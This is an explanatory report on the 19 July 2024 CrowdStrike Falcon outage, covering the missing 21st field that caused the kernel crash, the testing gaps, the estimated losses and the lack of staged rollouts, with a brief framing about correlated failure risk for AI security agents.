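# The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage and what it implies for language-model security agents

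## What happened on 19 July 2024?

On 19 July 2024 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its security software, Falcon, causing about 8.5 million Windows machines to crash. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, emergency call centres lost service and the British broadcaster Sky News went off the air. The file was part of a routine update, and no attacker was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many customers spent days restoring their machines.

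Organisations keep spare computers because machines often break down. Spares work well when failures are independent, meaning that one machine's breakdown doesn't make another's more likely. They may not help when failures are correlated, meaning that a shared cause brings many systems down together, just as a spare bulb doesn't help in a power cut. The CrowdStrike outage was a correlated failure. The same worry applies to language-model security agents, a newer kind of defensive software in which a language model investigates security alerts and proposes or carries out responses. If many organisations rely on agents from one vendor, or on one underlying model, a single fault might reach all of them.

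### The software that failed

Falcon is CrowdStrike's endpoint security software. An endpoint is a machine at the edge of a network, such as a laptop, a server or an airport check-in terminal. Endpoint security software runs on the machine, monitors what other programs do there, and reports or blocks activity that looks like an attack. CrowdStrike calls the program installed on each machine the sensor.

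Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the system keeps them apart, so if a web browser crashes, Windows closes it and the other programs carry on. Kernel mode is the most privileged level, and code there "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", according to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools*. A serious fault in kernel code stops the whole machine, and the user sees a blue error screen. Security companies accept this risk partly because kernel software can monitor everything on the machine, and partly because it is harder for attackers to switch off.

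A file of detection settings, not a program, caused the crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), published five days after the outage, distinguishes two kinds of material that the company's sensors receive. Sensor Content consists of detection code and machine-learning models that ship in a new release of the sensor. CrowdStrike tests it at length and rolls it out in stages, and customers decide when to install it. Rapid Response Content consists of detection settings that CrowdStrike sends from its cloud between releases so that the sensor can keep up with new methods of attack. These settings arrive in what the company calls channel files, and the faulty one was Channel File 291.

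A spam filter has the same division between a program and the data it reads, such as a list of blocked senders. Updating the list is usually safer than replacing the program. CrowdStrike correctly describes its Rapid Response Content as "not code or a kernel driver", but data can still crash the program that reads it. In this case, a mismatch in the number of data fields caused the sensor to read memory out of bounds. Because the sensor was reading the data in the kernel, the error crashed Windows too.

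### The 78 minutes

On 28 February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of its Windows sensor, which added a detection capability configured through channel file 291. CrowdStrike sent out the first settings on 5 March and three more sets between 8 and 24 April, all of which worked.

CrowdStrike released the next update, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July. It was just after midnight in New York, early morning in London and early afternoon in Sydney. On the American west coast it was still the evening of 18 July, which is presumably why Microsoft, based near Seattle, dates the update to that day.

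A machine could crash only if it ran Windows with sensor version 7.11 or later and received the file before CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after release. Mac and Linux machines were unaffected because the update was only for the Windows sensor. Windows computers that were switched off throughout those 78 minutes were also unaffected, because the defective version was gone by the time they reconnected.

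Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did little for those that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of these machines by hand, so recovery was uneven. Many systems were back within hours, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), and by 8 p.m. New York time on 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

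CrowdStrike adds that the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, partly because people turn computers off, according to a company spokesperson cited in *How CrowdStrike Stopped Everything* in Communications of the ACM. So 99% is about as close to normal as this measure can show. But the figure covers all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, so it does not show what share of the crashed machines customers had repaired. A small number could still have been awaiting repair.

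### How many machines crashed

The day after the outage, Microsoft's blog post *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* gave a current estimate of 8.5 million affected Windows devices, "or less than one percent of all Windows machines". The post gives neither a method nor a margin of error. *CrowdStrike IT outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, Microsoft says*, from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, points out that Microsoft receives performance data from many machines over the internet and could count them that way. This explanation is plausible, but Microsoft's post doesn't mention it.

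A week later, some of the press reported that Microsoft had admitted its estimate of 8.5 million affected devices was too low. They based this on one sentence in Microsoft's second post, the technical account of the crash, where Microsoft wrote that the number of devices which had generated crash reports "is a subset of the number of impacted devices previously shared". Crash reports come only from customers who choose to send them, and Microsoft collects only a sample. Slashdot's *Global Computer Outage Impact Vastly Underestimated, Microsoft Admits* took the sentence to mean that the 8.5 million was a subset of the true total. Cybersecurity Reads' *Microsoft admits 8.5 million CrowdStruck machines estimate was lowballed* (2024), a repost of a trade-press article, reasoned that Microsoft had reached 8.5 million by counting crash reports, and so must have missed every customer who sends none.

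The "impacted devices previously shared" are the 8.5 million, and the machines that sent crash reports are a smaller group within them, so both readings get the sentence backwards. The sizes fit this interpretation. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage*, from a news site that covers Microsoft, reads the chart in the same post as showing over 4 million crashes on over 2 million machines. Those machines are about a quarter of the 8.5 million, so the larger figure cannot be a plain count of crash reports. Microsoft did not revise the estimate in the second post or say that it was wrong, though it could be, since the method is unpublished.

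### Losses among large companies

The most quoted estimate of the financial damage is $5.4 billion, from *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) by Parametrix, a firm that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. The estimate covers the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, but excludes Microsoft because of its own part in the event. Parametrix judged that the outage disrupted 124 of the remaining 499 companies. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) gives the average loss as $43.6 million per affected company.

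Parametrix modelled this figure rather than adding up losses that companies had reported. It used its records of past cloud-service performance and its live monitoring of about 6,000 technology businesses. The estimate covers only direct losses, which the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains as lost revenue plus increased expenses. It excludes knock-on losses at firms that depend on the affected companies, as well as losses to smaller businesses, governments and most of the world outside the United States. The worldwide cost was therefore probably higher, but the model does not estimate by how much.

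The losses were uneven across industries. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) reports losses of $1.938 billion for health care, $1.149 billion for banking and about $860 million for just six airlines. Health care and banking together bore 57% of the loss while earning 20% of the revenue. Manufacturing, the largest sector by revenue, lost $36 million across 130 companies. Parametrix estimates a loss of $6 million per affected manufacturer, which implies that the outage disrupted only about six of them.

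Delta's accounts allow a partial check of Parametrix's estimate for airlines. Delta Air Lines (2024) reported that the outage directly reduced its revenue by about $380 million, mostly through refunds and compensation, and added $170 million in expenses. It also spent $50 million less on fuel because of cancelled flights. The net cost was therefore about $500 million, well over half of what Parametrix had modelled for all six airlines a few weeks before Delta disclosed its losses. Both figures can be right if Delta fared much worse than its rivals, as the flight data below suggest, but Parametrix may also have somewhat underestimated the airlines' losses.

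Insurers expected to pay for only a small part of the losses. Parametrix put the insured share of the Fortune 500 loss at 10% to 20%, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion, because large companies carry much of this risk themselves and buy policies with low limits. Fortune (2024) reported two other forecasts of insured losses, $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the risk analysts CyberCube. Three days after the outage, the rating agency Fitch had relayed preliminary market estimates in the middle to high single-digit billions of dollars worldwide. These forecasts differ in what they cover, but the size of the gap suggests the early loss figures were rough.

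### Hospitals

According to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), some of its members reported little or no effect on 19 July, while others were delaying, diverting or cancelling procedures. Some were affected only indirectly, because local emergency call centres were down.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, tried to measure the disruption from outside. They used a system that was already running on 19 July to detect ransomware attacks on American hospitals by checking whether the hospitals' computers answered over the internet. Every three hours it probed each hospital's internet addresses, and the researchers counted a disruption when the number that responded differed from its two-week average by at least two standard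 deviations. Every two and a half hours it also contacted the interfaces through which electronic health-record systems exchange data, and recorded which ones failed to reply.

Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption right after the update. The address scans alone detected 460 of them, the interface checks alone 206, and both methods 93. The researchers then examined 1,098 separate services that had gone offline and classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, staff portals to patient records and fetal monitoring. More than half of the services were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Of the disruptions that the address scans timed, 58% ended within six hours and about 8% lasted longer than two days.

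CrowdStrike called the study by Tully and colleagues "junk science". It objected that nobody had checked with the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows or had CrowdStrike installed, or whether a missing reply meant a real failure (quoted in Fierce Healthcare, *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, 2025). The objection is correct for any single hospital, and Tully and colleagues concede much of it, acknowledging that an address that doesn't reply is only a proxy for a broken system and that staff may have had a workaround.

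The objection is weaker against the total, at least for the hospitals detected by the interface checks. Those checks recorded an average of 6 failures a day in the two weeks before the outage, 128 on 19 July, and an average of 10.5 a day afterwards. The faulty update is by far the most likely cause of that jump, though another cause is possible in principle. The interface checks account for 299 of the 759 hospitals. Only the address scans detected the other 460, and for these the researchers report no comparable count for ordinary days. A noisy network will sometimes stray two standard deviations from its average when nothing is wrong. Parametrix's monitoring also shows that a separate outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud in the central United States disrupted other companies on 18 July. "Some 300 hospitals, and perhaps as many as 759" is a safer summary than the headline figure.

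None of this measures harm to patients. Tully and colleagues had no data on patient outcomes, and they note that such data are scarce for hospital computer failures in general. The outage may have led to deaths, and one technology executive told Communications of the ACM that at such a scale "it can easily be said that this cost lives".

### Flights

Airlines worldwide cancelled around 6,855 flights on 19 July, about 6% of the schedule, according to data from the analytics firm Cirium reported by Aviation News. Oxford Economics' *CrowdStrike update grounds thousands of flights* puts the three-day total at over 10,000 cancellations and 1.4 million passengers. Some flights are cancelled on any day, so the outage did not cause all of these cancellations.

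The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2024) lists 19,574 cancellations among 676,807 domestic flights for the whole of July, or 2.89%. As a rough comparison, the rate for the first half of the year was 1.4%, according to the department's *Summer Travel 2024* (2024). At that rate, airlines would have cancelled about 9,500 flights in July, some 10,000 fewer than they did. The outage did not cause all of the additional cancellations, since the department's *2024 Flight Cancellation Rate Below Pre-Pandemic Levels Heading into Labor Day Weekend* (2024) attributes July's disruption to the outage together with summer storms and record passenger numbers.

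Delta accounts for a large part of the excess. The airline, which later sued CrowdStrike, reported 7,000 cancellations over five days. *CrowdStrike Travel Chaos* (2024), by the aviation data company OAG, compares the carriers' recoveries. Spirit had the worst Friday, cancelling nearly a third of its flights, but was down to just under 10% by Sunday. United and American were close to normal after the weekend. Delta was still cancelling about 1,500 flights a day, a quarter of its schedule. An airline with its computers running again may still have crews and aircraft in the wrong cities, so losses depended on each company's recovery as well as on the number of machines that crashed.

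### Why under 1% of machines did so much harm

Microsoft attributed the disruption to CrowdStrike's use by "enterprises that run many critical services". CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 enterprise customers, Fortune reported, including nearly 60% of the Fortune 500. If the crashes affected all of them, the 8.5 million machines would average about 350 per customer, and more if some customers escaped. An organisation that loses hundreds of computers at once may be unable to operate, which also harms everyone who depends on it. The share of companies affected was small, like the share of machines. Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance worldwide.

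The timing of the release probably made the outage worse. In the Americas, the 78 minutes fell in the late evening and night, when many office computers were off and could not receive the file. The machines most likely to be online were those that run around the clock, such as servers and the computers used in hospitals, airports and emergency services. The file may therefore have disproportionately reached computers that other people's work depends on. This is an inference from the timing, as no one has published a breakdown of the crashed machines by type.

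Correlated failures made the outage worse. A hospital with two servers for the same job can survive the failure of either one. But if both run Windows and the same sensor, one faulty file can stop them within minutes of each other, leaving the hospital without a backup. Parametrix observes that the security software, bought as protection, had become a "risk aggregator" without its buyers noticing.

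The organisations that escaped disruption were often those that did not run CrowdStrike's software on Windows. China's major airlines flew close to their normal schedules, which OAG attributes to their not using CrowdStrike software. Large software companies were also little affected, which Parametrix attributes to their mostly running Linux on their cloud servers. About 700 of the 6,000 technology businesses that Parametrix monitors reported an interruption on 19 July, compared with around 300 on a normal working day. Some earlier cloud outages had disrupted more than 1,000, but health-care companies were much less exposed to those outages than to the CrowdStrike one.

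## What made the machines crash?

A mismatch between two parts of CrowdStrike's software caused the crash. A definitions file listed 21 fields for one type of detection rule to examine, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. The mismatch was harmless for almost five months, until 19 July, when CrowdStrike released the first rule that examined the 21st field.

### The missing 21st value

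The detection capability that CrowdStrike added in February concerned interprocess communication, the ways programs pass data to each other. On Windows, one of these is the named pipe, a channel that one program opens under a name so that others can connect to it. Ordinary software uses named pipes, but so do the toolkits attackers use to control computers they have broken into. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), published the day after the outage, the 19 July update targeted malicious named pipes the company had recently observed in such toolkits.

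CrowdStrike builds these detections in two parts. A Template Type is a detection capability inside the sensor with a fixed set of fields, like a blank form. A Template Instance is a completed form in which an analyst has specified what each field should match, and CrowdStrike sends it to sensors in a channel file. The entries are regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. A pattern can be narrow, such as one that matches only names beginning with certain letters, or it can be a wildcard, which matches anything. On each machine, a sensor component called the Content Interpreter compares the patterns with details of the machine's activity.

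CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published on 6 August, gives the fullest account of the fault. The definitions file listed 21 fields for the new Template Type, but the sensor code that collects each event's details for the Content Interpreter supplied values for only 20. CrowdStrike doesn't explain the mismatch, but it later fixed the code to supply the 21st value, so the error was presumably in the code rather than the definitions file.

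The missing value for field 21 did no harm at first. The four Template Instances that CrowdStrike released in March and April all had a wildcard in that field, and since a wildcard matches anything, the Content Interpreter never looked up the value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more instances, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21, so the Content Interpreter had to look up the missing value.

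After the file arrived, the machine crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of interprocess communication, which caused the Content Interpreter to apply the new rules. Windows programs routinely use named pipes, a form of interprocess communication, so most machines probably crashed soon afterward.

### Inside the crash

When Windows crashes, it can save a crash dump, a snapshot of the computer's memory and processor state at that moment. CrowdStrike published part of one from an affected machine, and readers can use it to trace the fault almost instruction by instruction.

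The sensor had just received a notification about a named pipe and had prepared 20 values for the Content Interpreter. It kept them as an array of 20 pointers, which are numbers that give locations in memory. Each pointed to a short record describing one piece of text. The pointers were eight bytes long and were stored side by side, so the code could find any one by starting at the beginning of the array and skipping eight bytes for each earlier entry.

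The new rule referred to entry 0x14. The prefix 0x marks a number in base 16, so 0x14 is one sixteen plus four, or 20. Programmers usually number array entries from zero, so the last of the array's 20 entries was entry 19, and entry 20 would have been a 21st. The sensor therefore skipped 20 × 8 = 160 bytes and read the next eight, which lay just past the end of the 160-byte array.

The memory just past the end of the array was readable, so the out-of-bounds read did not itself crash the machine. It returned the number ffffd6030000006a, again in base 16. CrowdStrike says only that this number "does not point to valid memory", but the addresses in the dump show where it probably came from. The first of the 20 text records began immediately after the array, where a 21st pointer would have been. The code reads the start of each record as the length of a text, and the final digits, 6a, are 106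 in decimal. The sensor apparently read a text length of 106, together with four bytes left over from some earlier use of the memory, and treated the combination as an address.

Before using the number, the code checked only whether it was zero. A pointer of zero, called a null pointer, conventionally means there is nothing to read, and the code would have skipped the next step. This number was not zero, so the sensor tried to read from address ffffd6030000006a. There was no valid memory there, and Windows stopped the machine.

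The published instructions show that the code fetched one array entry, chosen by the channel file. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025), a review of costly software failures, describes the bug slightly differently, as an iteration over 21 entries of a 20-entry array. A loop that always read all 21 entries would probably have crashed CrowdStrike's test machines before the sensor's release. The code that ran on 19 July could read past the end of the array only when a rule directed it there.

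Some crashed machines held channel files that contained only zeros. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* explains the zeros as a result of the crash rather than a sign that the company had sent out a blank file. When a program writes a new file, Windows first fills the disk space with zeros, so that nobody can read what was there before, and copies in the real contents a little later. The sensor was already using the real contents from memory when the machine crashed, before Windows had copied them to the disk.

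### Why the sensor could not recover

In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike described the Content Interpreter as "designed to gracefully handle exceptions from potentially problematic content". That sounds like protection against the failure that crashed the machines. An exception is a signal that an operation has failed. In many programming languages, a programmer can put a risky operation inside a "try-except" block, which runs other instructions if an exception occurs. A sensor might use such a block to skip a bad rule and carry on with the rest.

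A try-except block works only if the operating system passes the failure back to the program. Windows doesn't do this when kernel code reads from an invalid address in the system's own memory. The crash dump contains the standard description of this error, which includes the sentence "This cannot be protected by try-except." The dump's list of running routines shows that the sensor's read led to the Windows routine for memory faults, and then to the routine that halts the computer. Control never returned to the sensor's code, so any exception handling CrowdStrike had written for the Content Interpreter could not run.

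CrowdStrike's code lacked a bounds check, which compares the requested entry with the length of the array before reading anything. If a rule calls for entry 20 and the last entry is 19, the check prevents the read. CrowdStrike added this check on 25 July, along with another that compares the number of values supplied with the number that the channel file requires. If either check had been in place six days earlier, the new rule would probably have failed without crashing the computer.

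### How the fault got past five checks

CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis contains six findings. The first five concern checks that could have stopped the fault before it crashed any customer's machine. The sixth concerns the lack of a staged rollout, which affected how many machines received the file.

| | What was missing | Which check should have caught the fault | Why it did not | Fix and date |
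|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A comparison of the 21 declared fields with the 20 supplied values | The compiler that builds the sensor | It did not count the values | A count, written on 19 July and in use from 27 July |
| 2 | A bounds check | The Content Interpreter on each machine | It checked for a null pointer but not for the end of the array | Bounds check added on 25 July; update for customers' sensors due by 9 August |
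| 3 | Tests with a real pattern in every field | CrowdStrike's tests of the Template Type during development | There were 12 fixed test cases, and the test rules had a wildcard in field 21 | Tests of every field in every Template Type; undated, but done by 6 August |
| 4 | A correct count of the available values | The Content Validator, which checks content before release | It worked from the definition with 21 fields | Ban on real patterns in field 21, undated but in place by 6 August; general check due by 19 August |
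| 5 | A trial of each new Template Instance in the real Content Interpreter | Testing before each release | CrowdStrike relied on its March test of a different instance | Tests of every new instance; undated, but in place by 6 August |

On 6 August, CrowdStrike announced 9 and 19 August as target dates. Customers were safe from a repeat before then because the ban on real patterns in field 21 prevented CrowdStrike from creating another file of this kind, even for sensors that still supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike also used its new compiler check to examine every other Template Type on every operating system and found no other mismatch.

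CrowdStrike chose the 12 test cases to represent the ways customers would use the new capability, and ran them on every supported version of Windows. The tests were meant to check that the right data reached the Content Interpreter and that the right alerts came out. But someone had chosen the contents of the test channel file by hand and put a wildcard in field 21 of every rule, so running the tests more often, or on more versions of Windows, would not have exposed the problem.

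The March stress test had a similar weakness. It checked whether the new Template Type would slow machines down or produce too many alerts. To put the sensor under the heaviest load, CrowdStrike used a Template Instance that matched any possible value. This was a sensible way to measure load, but a rule that accepts any value doesn't need to read the value, so the test was unlikely to reveal that one was missing.

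The sensor had also passed Microsoft's certification programme. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows sensor for certification, and the tests use the latest channel files available at the time. Version 7.11 was tested before CrowdStrike had sent customers any rules for the new Template Type, and months before it wrote the faulty one. Delta Air Lines (2024), in its complaint against CrowdStrike, argues that the certified driver defined only 20 fields, and that later content updates changed the driver's behaviour without further verification by Microsoft. CrowdStrike replies that channel files are configuration data and not part of the driver. On either description, the certification could not have shown that the July file was safe.

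### Why the checks were not independent

Engineers use several layers of checking because each layer should catch some of what the others miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three checks each miss one faulty file in ten. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only one faulty file in a thousand. But if they all miss the same files for the same reason, one in ten will still get through, just as with a single check.

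The checks CrowdStrike relied on when it released the July rules did not show whether the sensor would supply a 21st value. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike gave three reasons for the release: the stress test in March, trust in the Content Validator, and the success of the earlier releases. The stress test and the earlier releases had never used field 21. The Content Validator did examine rules that used it, but it compared them with the definitions file, which listed 21 fields.

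The tool in which CrowdStrike's analysts wrote Template Instances was also based on the definitions file. It would have given an analyst 21 fields to fill in, and the Content Validator would then have confirmed that 21 was correct. Because the validator relied on the same file, it could detect where an instance departed from the definitions but not an error in the definitions themselves. Finding that error required comparing the definitions with the sensor itself, either by counting the values in the sensor's code or by running a rule that needed all of them.

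For the same reason, months of successful use could not reveal the fault. By July, a very large number of machines had been running version 7.11 and the earlier rules without crashing. That was good evidence that the sensor worked with a wildcard in field 21, but no number of these machines could show that it would work with a real pattern there. The staged rollout of the sensor itself, which began inside CrowdStrike and moved on to early adopters, could not reveal the fault either. Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar failure at Google Cloud in 2025. Google had released new code region by region without trouble because the faulty part ran only after a certain policy change, which came later.

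People working separately with different tools can also make the same mistake. Bernardi and colleagues recount the loss of Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform whose concrete base collapsed during a test in 1991, at a cost of about $700 million. Its engineers had estimated the forces on the structure by dividing it into a mesh of small elements and calculating the force on each. The mesh was too coarse around one critical component, so they underestimated the forces in its walls by 45%. An independent team checked the results with a different program, but its mesh was also too coarse to reveal the problem.

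### Did CrowdStrike test the file?

Delta's complaint alleges that if CrowdStrike had tested the update "on even one computer before deployment, the computer would have crashed". Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a Georgia state judge allowed the airline to try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. The ruling did not decide whether the claim was true.

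Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, had given a seemingly different account to a U.S. House committee in September 2024. He said the company had tested each rule in the file individually and the file "tested as clean or good", according to Cybersecurity Dive. In his written testimony, Meyers (2024) wrote that the new configurations had gone through "regular validation procedures" but the sensor's rules engine could not interpret them.

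Meyers and Delta seem to mean different things by testing, so their accounts conflict less than they appear to. Meyers blamed the Content Validator, so he probably meant that the validator had approved each rule. A validator compares a rule with a specification. It doesn't load the rule into a sensor on a Windows machine to see what happens, which is the kind of test Delta has in mind. Meyers also told the committee that the outage "was not a lack of following the process". That may well be right, but the process did not require CrowdStrike to run each new file before releasing it.

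The crash dump supports Delta's narrower claim that testing on one computer would have been enough to reveal the fault. A test machine with version 7.11 or later would have made the same out-of-bounds read as soon as Windows reported some named-pipe activity. It could have avoided crashing only if the bytes after the array happened to be zero or to form a readable address, which is unlikely when those bytes hold the length of a piece of text. CrowdStrike also effectively conceded that its earlier procedure was inadequate when it added a test of every new Template Instance as its fifth fix.

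It remains unclear why a company with thousands of large customers had no such test. The Stack, a technology news site, reported criticism that the root-cause analysis covered the technical causes and left out the organisational ones. It quoted the software engineer Lorin Hochstein, who argues that investigators can understand an incident only by reconstructing what people knew and what constraints they worked under when they made their decisions. CrowdStrike's three grounds for confidence provide part of that explanation. The pace of the work may be another part, since the company updated channel files several times a day and valued them for their speed, but CrowdStrike has not said that this was why it lacked the test.

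In a lawsuit, shareholders made a much stronger accusation, that CrowdStrike had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". Insurance Journal (2026) reports that they based this partly on former employees, and that a federal judge dismissed the suit in January 2026. The dismissal doesn't show that the testing was adequate, because the judge was deciding whether the shareholders had plausibly alleged fraud in what the company told investors. At that stage, a court assumes that properly pleaded facts are true and does not investigate them (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *In re CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2026). The accusation remains unproven, and it fits poorly with the detailed but flawed tests described in the root-cause analysis.

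### How much of the account others have confirmed

Almost everything known about the 21 fields, the test cases and the Content Validator comes from CrowdStrike, which had legal and commercial reasons to present its conduct favourably. The best outside evidence concerns the crash itself and comes from the technical account that Microsoft published on 27 July, ten days before the root-cause analysis. Its crash report shows a failure at the same instruction in the same CrowdStrike driver, just after the same check for a null pointer. The processor held the same entry number, 0x14. The invalid address, ffff840500000074, was different, but it also consisted of a small number, here 116, attached to what looks like the first half of a kernel address.

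Microsoft concluded that its observations "confirm CrowdStrike's analysis" that the driver had read memory out of bounds. It also found signs that the machine had read channel file 291. It did not examine how the file's contents led to the bad read, which it called outside the scope of its post, and its compressed crash reports did not contain enough of the driver's code to show the preceding steps. Microsoft's evidence therefore strongly supports CrowdStrike's account of the final moments of the crash and is consistent with a request for a 21st value, but it neither supports nor contradicts CrowdStrike's description of its tests.

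In July 2024 CrowdStrike promised independent reviews of its code and of its quality processes, from development to release. By 6 August it had engaged two software security companies, and its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reported that their work had begun.

The next day the company cited outside reviewers in a dispute about whether attackers could exploit the bug, as the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 had claimed. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), a reply to such claims, argues that the bug gave an attacker no way to write to memory or take control of a program, because the sensor treated the value it read as text and used it only for comparison with a pattern. CrowdStrike wrote that its team and two independent vendors had "rigorously examined" the claims and the system's design, but it did not name the vendors or attach anything they had written.

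CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reported that outside experts were still conducting regular reviews, which by then covered its code, quality processes and operating procedures. The post says the reviews had helped improve performance and reliability, but it gives no findings and again names no reviewers. CrowdStrike does not appear to have published either of the two reviews it commissioned in 2024.

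## Why did the update reach every machine at once?

By 19 July all of CrowdStrike's checks had missed the fault, but a staged rollout could still have limited the damage. In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small group of machines and checks for problems before releasing it to larger groups. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its sensor this way, but it sent detection settings to every connected sensor at once.

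### Two release paths

CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor gradually. After testing a version, it installed it on its own computers. It then released the version to early adopters, the customers who had chosen to try new versions first, and finally to everyone else. Customers could also keep any group of machines one or two versions behind the latest, which CrowdStrike calls N-1 and N-2.

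According to *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates*, a help page from Mount Holyoke College, early adopters get a new sensor version three to five days before its general release. The default setting, N-1, usually keeps a machine on a version not much more than 30 days old.

Rapid Response Content took a much shorter path. An analyst wrote the rules, the Content Validator checked them, and CrowdStrike's cloud sent the file to the sensors. At a congressional hearing in September 2024, CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers said that content updates "were distributed to all customers in one session" and that the company released 10 to 12 of them every day (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

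The version setting controlled which program a machine ran, but not the data files that the program read. A hospital that kept its servers on N-2, two versions behind the latest, as a precaution would have received the July file at the same time as everyone else. The older sensor probably wouldn't have prevented the crash either, because the crash required version 7.11 or later, and 7.11 dated from February. If N-1 is usually about a month old, N-2 is two or three months old, so by July a machine on N-2 was normally running something newer than 7.11.

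### CrowdStrike's reasons for releasing the file

CrowdStrike had three reasons for releasing the July rules: the March stress test, trust in the Content Validator and four earlier successes. None of these could have revealed the missing 21st value, but they justified different amounts of confidence before anyone knew about the fault.

CrowdStrike had run the stress test more than four months earlier, using a different Template Instance. The rule in the July update had not yet been written, so the company could learn very little about it from the test.

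The validator's record was a better reason. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it had been in place for over a decade and that, to his knowledge, this kind of fault had never appeared. At 11 updates a day, CrowdStrike would have released about 40,000 in ten years. One disaster in 40,000 is a low failure rate, but a company that releases updates this often should expect a rare failure eventually. Because each update went to the whole fleet, a single failure could reach every machine.

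The four earlier releases were the weakest reason to trust the update, even ignoring that they all had a wildcard in field 21. Four successes are too few to rule out a high failure rate. If one in six new instances were faulty, four in a row would still work about half the time. CrowdStrike had released six by the end of 19 July, and one of them was faulty.

All three reasons concern whether the file was safe, not how many machines should have received it first. A staged rollout limits the damage when a company has good reasons to trust a change but turns out to be wrong.

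### Why CrowdStrike did not stage its content

The sixth finding of CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis is one sentence: "Each Template Instance should be deployed in a staged rollout." It doesn't explain why the company had not followed this rule, although the other five findings describe what the company had been doing and how the fault got through.

Meyers came closest to an explanation at the hearing, where he said that content updates "had not previously been treated as code because they were strictly configuration information". The distinction is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it was a poor guide to the danger here because this file was configuration and could still make the sensor crash Windows.

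Representative Laurel Lee asked Meyers whether the lack of a phased release had been catastrophic. He replied only that the company had since adopted phased releases. He also said he did not believe it was an industry standard to treat content updates as code.

Releasing updates in stages was already a familiar idea in 2024, and at least one large vendor had adopted it long before. Meyers may still be right that no common standard required it for content. Representative Eric Swalwell reminded the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had begun releasing updates incrementally after a faulty one crashed customers' machines in 2007. Microsoft says it staggers updates to its own security product, Defender, monitors each one and can reverse it. SentinelOne, a competitor of CrowdStrike, said in 2025 that it had followed good engineering and deployment practices "for years", though its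 statement does not specifically mention detection settings.

Commercial pressure is another possible explanation. In a written question after the hearing, the committee's chairman cited a Semafor article in which almost two dozen former employees accused CrowdStrike of putting speed before quality. The company denied that poor quality control had caused the outage and that its staff faced rushed deadlines and excessive workloads. Neither the accusation nor the denial deals with the decision to release content all at once.

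### The case for speed

Speed matters in computer security. According to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), CrowdStrike built its business around the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), an idea from military combat, where the side that completes the loop faster has the advantage. Attackers have been taking less time to get from breaking into one machine to moving to others and stealing data or doing damage. A new detection rule is of little use to a customer if it arrives after the attackers have finished, and each hour of delay leaves customers exposed to a technique that their security company already knows how to detect.

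Meyers's second argument is "community immunity", his term for CrowdStrike using what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the others. The benefit is greatest if protection spreads faster than the attackers do. Attackers who see a technique fail at one company may also hurry to use it elsewhere, so protection matters more in the first hours than later.

Both arguments are strongest for a rule that blocks an attack already under way. The July update was only meant to gather data on possible new techniques. Analysts use such data to find attacks and write better rules, so delaying the update would have done some harm, especially as CrowdStrike had seen the named pipes in real attackers' toolkits. But waiting half an hour for more data is much less serious than waiting that long for a rule that stops ransomware. CrowdStrike's delivery system sent both kinds of update to everyone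 immediately.

### What a small first group would have changed

Engineers call the successive groups in a staged rollout rings. The first and smallest is the canary, after the birds that miners once took underground to warn them of poisonous gas. A rough calculation shows how much a canary could have helped on 19 July. It rests on four assumptions:

- Fleet: the 8.5 million machines that crashed are all the machines that would have received the file.
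- First ring: CrowdStrike picks either 0.1% or 1% of them at random.
- Pause: it waits 30 minutes, and every machine in the ring crashes within that time.
- Stopping rule: the rollout continues only if the machines in the ring are still working.

| First ring | Machines that crash if the file is faulty | Machines spared | Protection delayed if the file is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as on 19 July | 8,500,000 | 0 | None |
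| 1% | 85,000 | 8,415,000 | 4.2 million machine-hours |
| 0.1% | 8,500 | 8,491,500 | 4.2 million machine-hours |

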